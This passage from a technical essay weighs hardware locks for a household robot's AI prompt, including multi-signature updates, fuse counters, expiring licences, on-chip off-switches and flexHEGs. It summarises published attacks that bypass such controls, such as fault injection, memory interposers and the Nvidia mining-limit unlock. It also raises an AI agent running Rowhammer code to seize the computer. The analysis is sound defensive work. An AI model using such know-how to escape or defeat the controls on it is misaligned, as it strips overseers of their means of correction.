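| Several keys and a minimum number of signatures | Enough keyholders acting together | Lost keys or disagreements can block a correction |
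| Permission that expires | Whoever issues the renewals | Robots stop working if renewals stop |

Expiring permission can accompany any of the other designs.

### Sharing control of the key

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a procedure for updates that need signatures from *k* out of *n* authorised signers. Under this procedure, the robot would hash the new prompt and check the signatures one by one, ignoring any from an unknown signer and any second signature from the same signer. It would accept the prompt once it had found *k* valid signatures. Without the check for repeats, one keyholder could supply the same signature *k* times.

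If a thief has a probability *p* of getting each key, independently of the others, the chance that the thief gets enough of them is:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft during the robot's life, and also a 5% chance that its holder loses it:

| Signatures needed | Thief can sign updates | Nobody can sign updates any more |
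|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures depend on the keys being independent. If the maker kept all five in one office, a single burglary or court order could compromise them all. The maker would do better to give some to outsiders, such as a testing laboratory and a consumer organisation.

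Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. For example, adjusting the arm's force limit within a fixed range might take two signatures, while replacing the whole prompt might take four. They would also let an update change who approves later updates. That helps if a keyholder goes out of business, but it also lets any group large enough to pass an update remove all the other keyholders.

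### Version counters

A prompt's signature stays valid after the maker releases a newer version. Suppose version 6 lets the robot open the medicine cabinet for a child who claims to have a parent's permission. The maker corrects this in version 7, but anyone who can write to the robot's disk could put version 6 back, and its signature would still pass the check.

A counter made of fuses prevents the robot from returning to an older prompt. Suppose the maker sets aside 32 fuses and includes a version number in the data it signs. The robot counts the burned fuses and rejects any prompt whose version number is lower than that count. After installing version 7, it burns one more fuse, which raises the count from six to seven, so it will never accept version 6 again.

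A number stored in 32 fuses can increase at most 32 times, while an ordinary 32-bit number can go above four billion. A burned fuse can't return to 0, so every increase has to burn at least one more fuse, however the number is encoded. Caliptra's 128-bit firmware version can likewise increase at most 128 times.

If the maker burned a fuse every month, the 32 fuses would last two years and eight months. It can make them last longer by burning one only when an older prompt is dangerous. At four fuses a year, they would last eight years.

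Once all 32 fuses are blown, the robot can still accept new prompts numbered 32, but it can no longer tell which is newer. If one of them is faulty, the maker can release a correction but can't stop someone from restoring the faulty one. A blocklist of withdrawn prompts doesn't solve this, because it needs its own working counter to stop someone from restoring an older copy of the list. The robot could instead refuse all further prompts, but the household would then be left with the last one permanently. Setting aside more fuses at the start is easier, and there is room for them because a list of keys needs only 256 of the robot's 2,048 bits.

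An attacker with the signing key could also use up the counter by signing a prompt numbered 32. Each robot that installed it would burn all its remaining fuses and reject every earlier prompt. Capping the number of fuses one update can burn would limit the damage.

The robot should install and test a new prompt before burning the fuse. If it burned the fuse first and the download was damaged, it would have no prompt it could accept.

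Suppose version 8 is properly signed but worse than version 7. The maker can't return robots to version 7, so it has to sign the old wording again as version 9, which uses up another fuse. Meanwhile, every robot that has installed version 8 follows the faulty rule and still passes all its checks.

A counter also can't make anyone install the correction. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a faulty release stays usable on any chip last updated before that release. The owner of a robot still running version 5 could install the faulty version 6 long after the maker had replaced it. To prevent this, the maker needs to issue permissions that expire.

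### Offline licensing

Petrie's paper works out the details of such a permission for AI chips. The idea, called offline licensing, came from earlier reports on enforcing US export controls. A chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a signed licence from a regulator:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence. This is a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
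2. The chip checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the identity number is its own and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops until it gets another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days. The owner can deliver the licence to the chip by any route, so the chip never has to go online. The licence has to expire because an owner could block a switch-off command by disconnecting the chip from the network.

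The difficult part is recording which licences the chip has used. If the owner could restore an earlier copy of the record, they could reuse one licence forever. Fuses prevent this, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a regulator trying to stop a chip might have to wait that long. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence that includes that number, but the owner would then need to contact the regulator at every start. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

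In this design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chip's manufacturer signs. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's private key could therefore replace the regulator's key with their own. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would not prevent this.

Petrie thought a version for existing chips could be ready within a year, since NVIDIA's documentation suggests that its H100 already has the necessary security features. The design controls only whether a chip runs, but in Petrie and Aarne's version each licence also states the lowest software version the device may use. If the robot's licence lasted three months, an owner could delay a corrected prompt by at most three months. Shorter licences would spread corrections faster but make the robot more dependent on its maker and its broadband.

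### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit, called a security block, controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number as a challenge, and the owner passes the challenges to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs each challenge, and the signature is the licence. The block checks it against a public key and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

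The random challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, receiving two licences per block per day, would accumulate about 3.7 trillion old licences in five years. The chance that a new challenge matched any of them would be about 1 in 10^26.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas finding one weakness in a system is usually enough. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

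In the main design, the public key is part of the chip's fixed wiring, because someone could write the wrong key into antifuses after manufacture. Petrie uses antifuses in three variants, so that one discovery can't defeat every block:

- A block without a random number generator makes each challenge from its identity number and a counter. Each licence burns one antifuse, so 2,000 are enough for daily licences over five years. Burning them requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.
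- A block without public-key cryptography keeps a 256-bit secret key in antifuses and shares it with the authoriser. This gives an attacker something to extract, so each block needs a different key.
- A block without any cryptography shares 10,000 random bits with the authoriser. Each challenge names 50 positions, and the licence consists of the bits stored there.

The last variant gets weaker with each licence, because every licence reveals part of the secret. Petrie calculates that 100 licences would reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical challenge and would have to guess the rest. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations takes about a year. This estimate may be too optimistic, because an attacker who can request a new challenge after each wrong guess will sometimes get one made up mostly of known bits. The chance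 of success per attempt is then (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million, which reduces the time to about three weeks. The attacker would still have to repeat this for every block with a different secret.

All the blocks that use public keys depend on the authoriser's private keys. A thief who copied those keys could license every chip that relied on them, and destroying every copy would permanently shut those chips down. Backups reduce the risk of losing the keys but make them easier to steal. Petrie therefore recommends requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

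The paper describes an on/off switch. It leaves for future work an extension in which a licence permits only particular weights or approved tasks, which would come close to a behavioural lock. The blocks would then need some way to identify what the chip was running.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The "guarantee processor" described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could do that job. It sits beside each AI chip to block forbidden operations, and it can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip and check them against a set of rules. The chip and the processor share a tamper-resistant enclosure that erases their secret keys if someone tries to open it.

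A developer could use this system to let its model run only with chosen safeguards. It could encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them, and those devices would not run the model without, say, a particular guardrail. The robot's maker could do the same with a model it had trained itself. If an owner then removed the guardrail, the robot would not work.

The rules can change, but no single party controls them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic arrangement for use between countries:

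- Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign a new set of rules.
- The rules expire after a fixed time, such as three months, so that users have to install the latest ones.
- If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

The last provision stops one approver from shutting down every device by refusing to sign. But any approver can veto a new restriction, so the rules can be no stricter than the most permissive approver will accept. A robot maker that shared its keys with a consumer organisation would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

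The proposal has become less ambitious since its early versions. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and described chips that would check every rule themselves, without inspections or a register of owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers this unlikely to work, at least at first. Many safety properties are too vague for a processor to check, and malicious intent doesn't show up in a computation. If someone uses a model to look for software flaws, the processor can't detect whether they plan to repair or exploit them. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that if manufacturers built the system into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development.

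### Keys that weaken with age

All these designs except a single burned-in prompt hash rely on signatures, which can become easier to forge over time. In RSA, a long-established signature method, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key and sign whatever they like.

In March 1999, the Netscape browser came with a 512-bit RSA key that it used to verify websites' identities. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes recovering the key's two primes with free software and a desktop computer. This did no harm because Netscape had removed the key in 2002. A device with the same key locked into its fuses would still use it, so a hobbyist could now sign software that the device would accept.

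Longer keys are becoming easier to break too. On 19 September, Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and gives the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running at once. The previous record, 862 bits, had lasted only 16 days.

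The next common size is 1,024 bits. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures. Forgery matters more for the robot, because an attacker who can forge one signature on a malicious prompt doesn't need the private key. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure against these attacks.

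A longer RSA key may not be safe for the life of a robot, however. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and withheld the details. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the problem and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Ed25519, whose short keys would otherwise suit the robot's fuses, is based on elliptic curves, and so is the key that Petrie's main design wires permanently into every security block. Petrie anticipated this risk and recommended including blocks that use other methods.

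Sharing control among several keyholders gives no protection against a break in the cryptographic method if all their keys use the same one. The 0.1% in the table for three keys out of five assumes that thieves have to steal each key separately, but someone who found a fast way to break elliptic curves could work out all five private keys from the public keys.

NIST (2026) urges organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers, and remains confident in its own standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several of those standards. The attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, so it poses no practical danger now. The group still recommends combining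 methods based on different mathematics and building systems that can replace any one of them quickly.

Locked fuses make it difficult to replace a broken key quickly, so the maker has to plan for replacement at the factory. It could burn in the hash of a list of keys that use several unrelated signature methods, and require signatures of two different types on every prompt, so that an attacker would have to break both methods. The list could include spare keys, and each key could have a fuse that cancels it. Post-quantum keys tend to be long, but they take up no extra fuse space because the fuses hold only the list's hash. Robots that stay offline would keep trusting a broken key until someone updated them, and an attacker might reach them first.

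A burned-in prompt hash avoids this problem because factoring large numbers doesn't help anyone find a second prompt with the same SHA-256 hash. A design whose rule can't be corrected is therefore also less exposed to advances in breaking signatures.

### Owner and maker

Each design that allows updates gives someone power over someone else's robot. There is a good case for restricting the owner, because a household robot can harm people who never agreed to live with it. Without a lock, an abusive partner who owned the robot could rewrite its prompt to make it stop someone from leaving the house.

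But the maker could use the same key to require a subscription, block repairs by other companies or send camera images to its own servers. A government could order the maker to do any of these things. The owner would have to accept the new prompt or lose the use of the robot once the licence expired. If the maker went bankrupt and nobody took over its keys, every robot would stop working when its last licence expired.

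*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that licensing individual devices would give governments much more power over the people who use them, and that governments could abuse this power. It recommends enforcing rules only on specialised AI chips and never on personal communication devices. A household robot falls between the two, since it may contain an AI chip but also has a camera in a private home. The paper also argues that governments convinced of AI's dangers would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that this system would make it more private and accountable. That argument comes from people who want the system built, and it applies less well to a robot that mainly endangers one household than to a data centre.

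Some of the paper's safeguards would work in a home. It suggests requiring all the approvers to sign a new rule but letting any one of them issue a licence, so that restrictions are hard to add and permission is easy to renew. For the robot, the maker and a consumer organisation would both have to sign each new prompt, but either could renew the licence. The maker then couldn't impose a subscription alone, and the robots would keep working if it went bankrupt.

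The maker could also leave the robot's identity number out of the licence. A licence that stated only an expiry date and a minimum prompt version would be the same for every household, so the maker couldn't use it to switch off a complaining customer's robot. But the maker also couldn't switch off a stolen robot, and each robot would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes another safeguard, a basic set of permissions that nobody can revoke, which it compares to a bill of rights. A robot with an expired licence might still vacuum and carry laundry but not operate the door lock. The maker would have to choose these permissions carefully, because it couldn't force owners to install a correction if a permission turned out to be dangerous. The proposal would also let owners bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period. For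 example, a family could commit its robot to staying out of a lodger's room for a year, and the lodger could verify that nobody in the family could cancel the rule.

One possible compromise follows Google's Pixel phones, which let owners install their own key. The robot could run any prompt its owner had signed, but the front door and the medicine cabinet would accept commands only from a robot running a jointly approved prompt. The owner would control most of what the robot did, and the maker's rules would apply only where a mistake could seriously hurt someone else.

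## Attacks on the device itself

A hardware lock works only if the robot's chip reads its fuses correctly and runs its start-up code as written. An owner with physical access to the robot can interfere with both. The best evidence of how well the lock would resist such interference comes from attacks on similar parts in microcontrollers, servers and graphics cards.

### Stored values that a chip misreads

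In August 2024, the British company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a one-dollar microcontroller that keeps its start-up keys and security settings in antifuses. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within a month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries then succeeded, and each won the full $20,000. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip's defences, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*, list the equipment that each attack needs:

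| Attacker | Equipment | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage-fault equipment, altered chip | The chip misreads its settings and reopens its debug port | New chip |
| Marius Muench | Voltage-fault equipment | The chip runs unsigned code | Fuse setting or new chip |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser, altered chip | Unsigned code passes the signature check | New chip |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | The user can read and write locked antifuses | Fuse setting or new chip |
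| IOActive | Focused ion beam | The attacker reads the stored bits in pairs | Storing secrets differently |

All five attacks require physical access, so the robot's owner could carry them out, as could a thief or repair shop that has the robot for long enough. Nobody can carry them out just by talking to the robot.

Cullen's attack is a warning for any design that relies on a stored hash, because it worked even though the antifuses held the correct values throughout. A disturbance in the power supply made the circuit that reads them return a fixed number instead. As a defence, the chip also read a known value, which should have come back wrong if the power failed. But the attack could make the chip read that same known value in place of its security settings, and as a setting it allowed debugging. A similar fault might make the robot skip its start-up checks without any change to the fuses.

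Hextree's attack could defeat a lock on empty slots. The RP2350's start-up code restricts access to the antifuses before it accepts commands over USB, and Hextree's pulses stopped that restriction from taking effect. If the robot's lock bits also depended on start-up code, its owner could use a similar attack to burn the hash of a malicious prompt into an unused slot. Lock bits that act directly on the writing circuit would be harder to bypass.

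Reading the antifuses is more expensive. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, estimate that a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to prepare and then one or two days per chip. The attack uses an ion-beam instrument that costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour. It destroys the chip because it strips away the layers above the antifuses.

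A secret phrase or a key that decrypts the weights might be worth this effort, but the hash of a public prompt isn't. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as a pair, either 01 or 10, because the attack in its current form can't distinguish the two. This doubles the space each secret takes up, a significant drawback on a chip with only 2,048 write-once bits.

### Start-up code that nobody can patch

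Muench and Courdesses attacked the program in the RP2350's ROM. Muench made the chip skip one instruction, after which it ran code without checking the signature. Courdesses used a laser pulse to make the chip hash a properly signed program instead of the unsigned one it was about to run, so the check passed and the unsigned program ran. On the robot, a fault like this could make the software hash the approved prompt and then run a malicious one, even if the programmers had left no gap between checking the prompt and using it.

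These attacks took skill, and Muench describes several months of work with many dead ends. But *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacks got past the RP2350's existing countermeasures, including circuits that detect sudden changes in voltage. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated both how well those circuits worked and how costly and difficult a laser attack would be.

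Unlike an ordinary program, ROM can't be updated, so Raspberry Pi had to change the chip's wiring to fix the flaw. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced the corrected version in July 2025, by which time the company had sold over half a million of its own boards with the chip. Boards with the original version have the flawed ROM permanently. A robot maker in this position would have to replace the computer in every robot it had sold, and an owner who wanted to break the lock would have good reason to refuse the replacement.

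For two of the three ROM flaws, a device maker can burn a fuse that turns off the function the attacker needs. One of these fixes also disables USB updates. The robot's maker could reserve a few fuses for this purpose and leave them writable after the sale, as long as each one can only turn something off. Someone who gained access to these fuses could disable useful functions but couldn't add a permission.

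The RP2350's software encryption has held up better. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to anyone who could recover the decryption key by measuring the chip's power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, from January 2026, reports that nobody had won, so the company turned off some defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to October. This is encouraging, though a prize of that size may not attract the best attackers.

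### Protected environments with exposed memory

Once the robot has checked its prompt and weights, it relies on a protected environment to keep them unchanged. In most servers, the processor encrypts such data before storing it in separate memory modules. Someone with access to the machine can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

KU Leuven, a Belgian university, describes an interposer that cost less than 50 euros and broke Intel's and AMD's protections. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports a different attack that used less than $1,000 of second-hand parts. The times below come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer who works with protected environments.

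| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | $10 | Broke AMD's protections; AMD issued a software fix |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key in about 15 minutes |
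| DDRop | September 2026 | Low-cost | Made Intel and AMD servers read old data; forged Intel attestations |

Earlier research had put the cost of an interposer attack at around $170,000. In a conference poster on TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring equipment. They also extracted signing keys from a protected environment on AMD's newest servers. With an Intel key, they passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work without protection.

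TEE.fail exploits a design choice that allowed more memory to be protected. On these servers, encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but protected only 512 megabytes, while the server design protects up to a terabyte. The robot's model takes up 16 gigabytes, about 30 times the earlier design's limit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has discontinued the earlier design, partly because it was slow, and calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

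*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor can confirm that the data in its memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The attack exploits this without decrypting anything, using an interposer that silently discards new data so that the processor reads whatever was there before. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes but also needs control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). If a similar attack worked on the robot, the robot might check a new prompt, and an owner might then get the model to use a withdrawn one that was still in memory.

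The chip makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. Both companies designed the server versions for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep attackers away from the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, which make even a 15-minute attack much harder to carry out.

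KU Leuven warns that insiders such as maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The forum post's author thinks such an attack would be hard to keep secret because several people would have to know about it, and worries more about secret legal orders that force a cloud company to cooperate. Some operators of protected environments now require proof that a machine is in a guarded data centre. That requirement can't protect a robot in someone's living room, where the owner is the attacker and nobody guards the hardware.

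Forged attestations could also harm other people in the house. If a lodger's phone checked a signed record of the robot's current prompt, an owner who had extracted the attestation key could send the phone a valid-looking record while the robot ran a different prompt. The robot's memory would probably be soldered to its circuit board, which makes an interposer harder to fit than on a server, but the owner could take as long as they needed.

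Some recent attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which the software that manages an AMD server's virtual machines can read and change protected memory, or forge attestations. The threat comes mainly from insiders at cloud companies. To use the attack against a robot with the same kind of processor, an attacker would first have to get past verified start-up and replace that software.

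Rowhammer attacks are more likely to come from the model acting as an agent. They access some memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes one that gets past the error correction on an NVIDIA workstation card and gives the attacker full control of the computer. A model that could write and run its own GPU programs might do the same, as might a remote user who persuaded it to run one. The robot's maker can prevent this by never letting the model run code of its own.

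Attestation can also fail when the hardware works correctly. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can show a user the valid attestation of a genuine protected server but divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. It matters most for models used over the internet, where an insider or a remote attacker could redirect traffic. The robot doesn't use such a connection when it checks its own prompt.

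### Nvidia's limit on mining

In 2021, people who wanted to earn cryptocurrency were buying up graphics cards intended for video games. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate, a limit that slowed mining but left games unaffected. It is one of the few real examples of an attempt to block a behaviour on a mass-market chip, and the adversary was the card's owner.

Nvidia undid the first version of the limit by releasing a driver without it (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). A signature check would not have helped, because the driver was genuine. Nvidia then introduced a revised limit. By August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, had restored 70% of the cards' mining performance, and in May 2022 it restored full performance on most models. The full bypass had taken a year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining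 limiter has been fully unlocked*. Soon afterwards, NiceHash reached 90% on the last two models, which had a newer version of the limit (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

Owners didn't have to open their computers or understand how the bypass worked. They downloaded a program that paid for itself by earning more cryptocurrency. The limit might still have partly worked, since it made the cards less attractive to miners for some months. But a safety rule that lasted only a year would be inadequate for a robot that stays in a home for ten years.

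The comparison somewhat understates how hard the robot would be to attack, because Nvidia's limit worked like a blocklist, while the robot can have an allowlist of programs. The robot's owner would need to find a flaw in the checks themselves, and couldn't just disguise one activity as another.

Restricting a chip more heavily doesn't always work either. Nvidia also sold the CMP 170HX, a mining card with much of its computing power disabled. In September 2026, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) presented a way to restore the card's full speed of 200 trillion operations a second and all 64 gigabytes of its usable memory. The talk's title compares the unlocked card to the A100, one of Nvidia's data-centre AI chips. This would worry a government that relied on disabled features to keep powerful chips from certain users.

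### One device or every device

The damage from a broken lock depends on how much work it takes to break the next one. If it costs *F* to develop an attack and *c* to carry it out on each device, breaking *N* devices costs:

F + cN

For the ion-beam attack on antifuses, *c* is large. If each chip took eight hours of machine time at $200 an hour, reading 1,000 of them would cost $1.6 million. At one chip a day, the work would occupy one instrument for nearly three years. For NiceHash's program, *c* was close to zero, because one successful attack unlocked every card of the same type.

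A physical attack on one device can also compromise every other device if the attacker extracts something that works on them all. In TEE.fail, a key extracted from one Intel processor can sign forged attestations for any other, and the researchers set up an automated service that produced these forgeries. Intel added to its list of revoked keys in response, but noted that anyone who checks an attestation against an old copy of the list will still accept the fakes. The lodger's phone would need the latest list each time it checked the robot.

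If every robot shares a secret phrase, someone who extracts it from one robot could use it on all the others. Encrypted weights have a similar weakness even when each chip has a different key, because someone who decrypted the model on one robot could publish it. The maker should therefore give each robot its own secrets where possible, and assume that anything common to all robots will eventually leak.

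The owner is the hardest adversary to stop. A burglar or a dishonest data-centre technician has to finish before someone notices, while an owner can spend months on an attack, buy spare robots to practise on and keep the robot offline so it never receives a correction. Parts costing $1,000 add little to the price of a household robot.

Making each device expensive to break would stop most people from unlocking their robots out of curiosity, and would prevent a company from cheaply unlocking thousands. It would protect less well against an abusive partner who wants to control one household, because that person has to break only one robot.

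### Rohlf's criticism and the replies

In a blog post, Rohlf (2024) criticises proposals to build government limits on AI training into chips. Rohlf compares these limits to the technology that film and music companies use to prevent copying. In both cases, the company has to give the protection mechanism to the person it is meant to restrict. A government that wants to get around export controls could buy many chips to experiment on, extract their firmware and search it for errors. It might also steal the source code. Rohlf concludes that people should expect adversaries to find and exploit any flaw, and that a mechanism has to be nearly perfect to be of much use for long.

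Rohlf judges a design mainly by how much it costs to attack each device. If every chip contains the same programming error, one exploit defeats them all cheaply. If each chip has a unique key that an attacker can extract only with custom equipment, the total cost rises with every chip attacked. Rohlf also argues that export controls achieve nothing if buyers can switch to chips of similar power that lack the mechanism. An owner who wants a robot without rules could likewise buy one from a different maker, unless the law required every maker to include a lock.

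Rohlf acknowledges that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has largely withstood attack in recent years. He attributes this to attackers investing less in it, because breaking into an iPhone is worth much less than defeating export controls. By that reasoning, a household robot is more likely to withstand attack than an AI training chip, since few governments would spend millions to change the robot's rules. But small rewards have also been enough to motivate successful attacks. The prize for breaking the RP2350 was only $20,000, and the people who defeated Nvidia's limit were miners hoping to increase their earnings slightly.

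Supporters of these mechanisms accept much of this criticism. O'Gara and colleagues say strong protection against tampering is essential, possibly even against tampering by states. One response is to add redundancy, as Petrie's design does by putting thousands of separate off-switches on a chip. Putting the lock in hardware removes many software errors, but Rohlf points out that it also raises the cost of each chip, takes up space that could hold processing cores and makes the mechanism harder to update.

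Another defence is to enclose the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and want to know whether a data centre has altered many of its chips. A *tamper-responding* enclosure permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. Petrie and Aarne consider this second kind necessary for promises about future use, because evidence of tampering doesn't stop an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

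A seal on the robot would help an investigator find out after an accident whether the owner had modified it, but it would not stop the owner from doing so. To prevent modification, the robot needs an enclosure that responds to tampering by erasing the key its arms and door lock require before they accept a command. The enclosure would need its own battery, since the owner could otherwise switch the robot off and open it without triggering the erasure. It would also have to distinguish tampering from accidental damage, or a fall down the stairs could permanently disable a family's robot.

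As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers would accept an extra cost for such protection of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from senior decision-makers. For a $10,000 robot, that would be $100 to $200, $500 and $2,000. A household may be less willing to pay than an AI company, because the buyer would be paying for a part mainly meant to restrict them.
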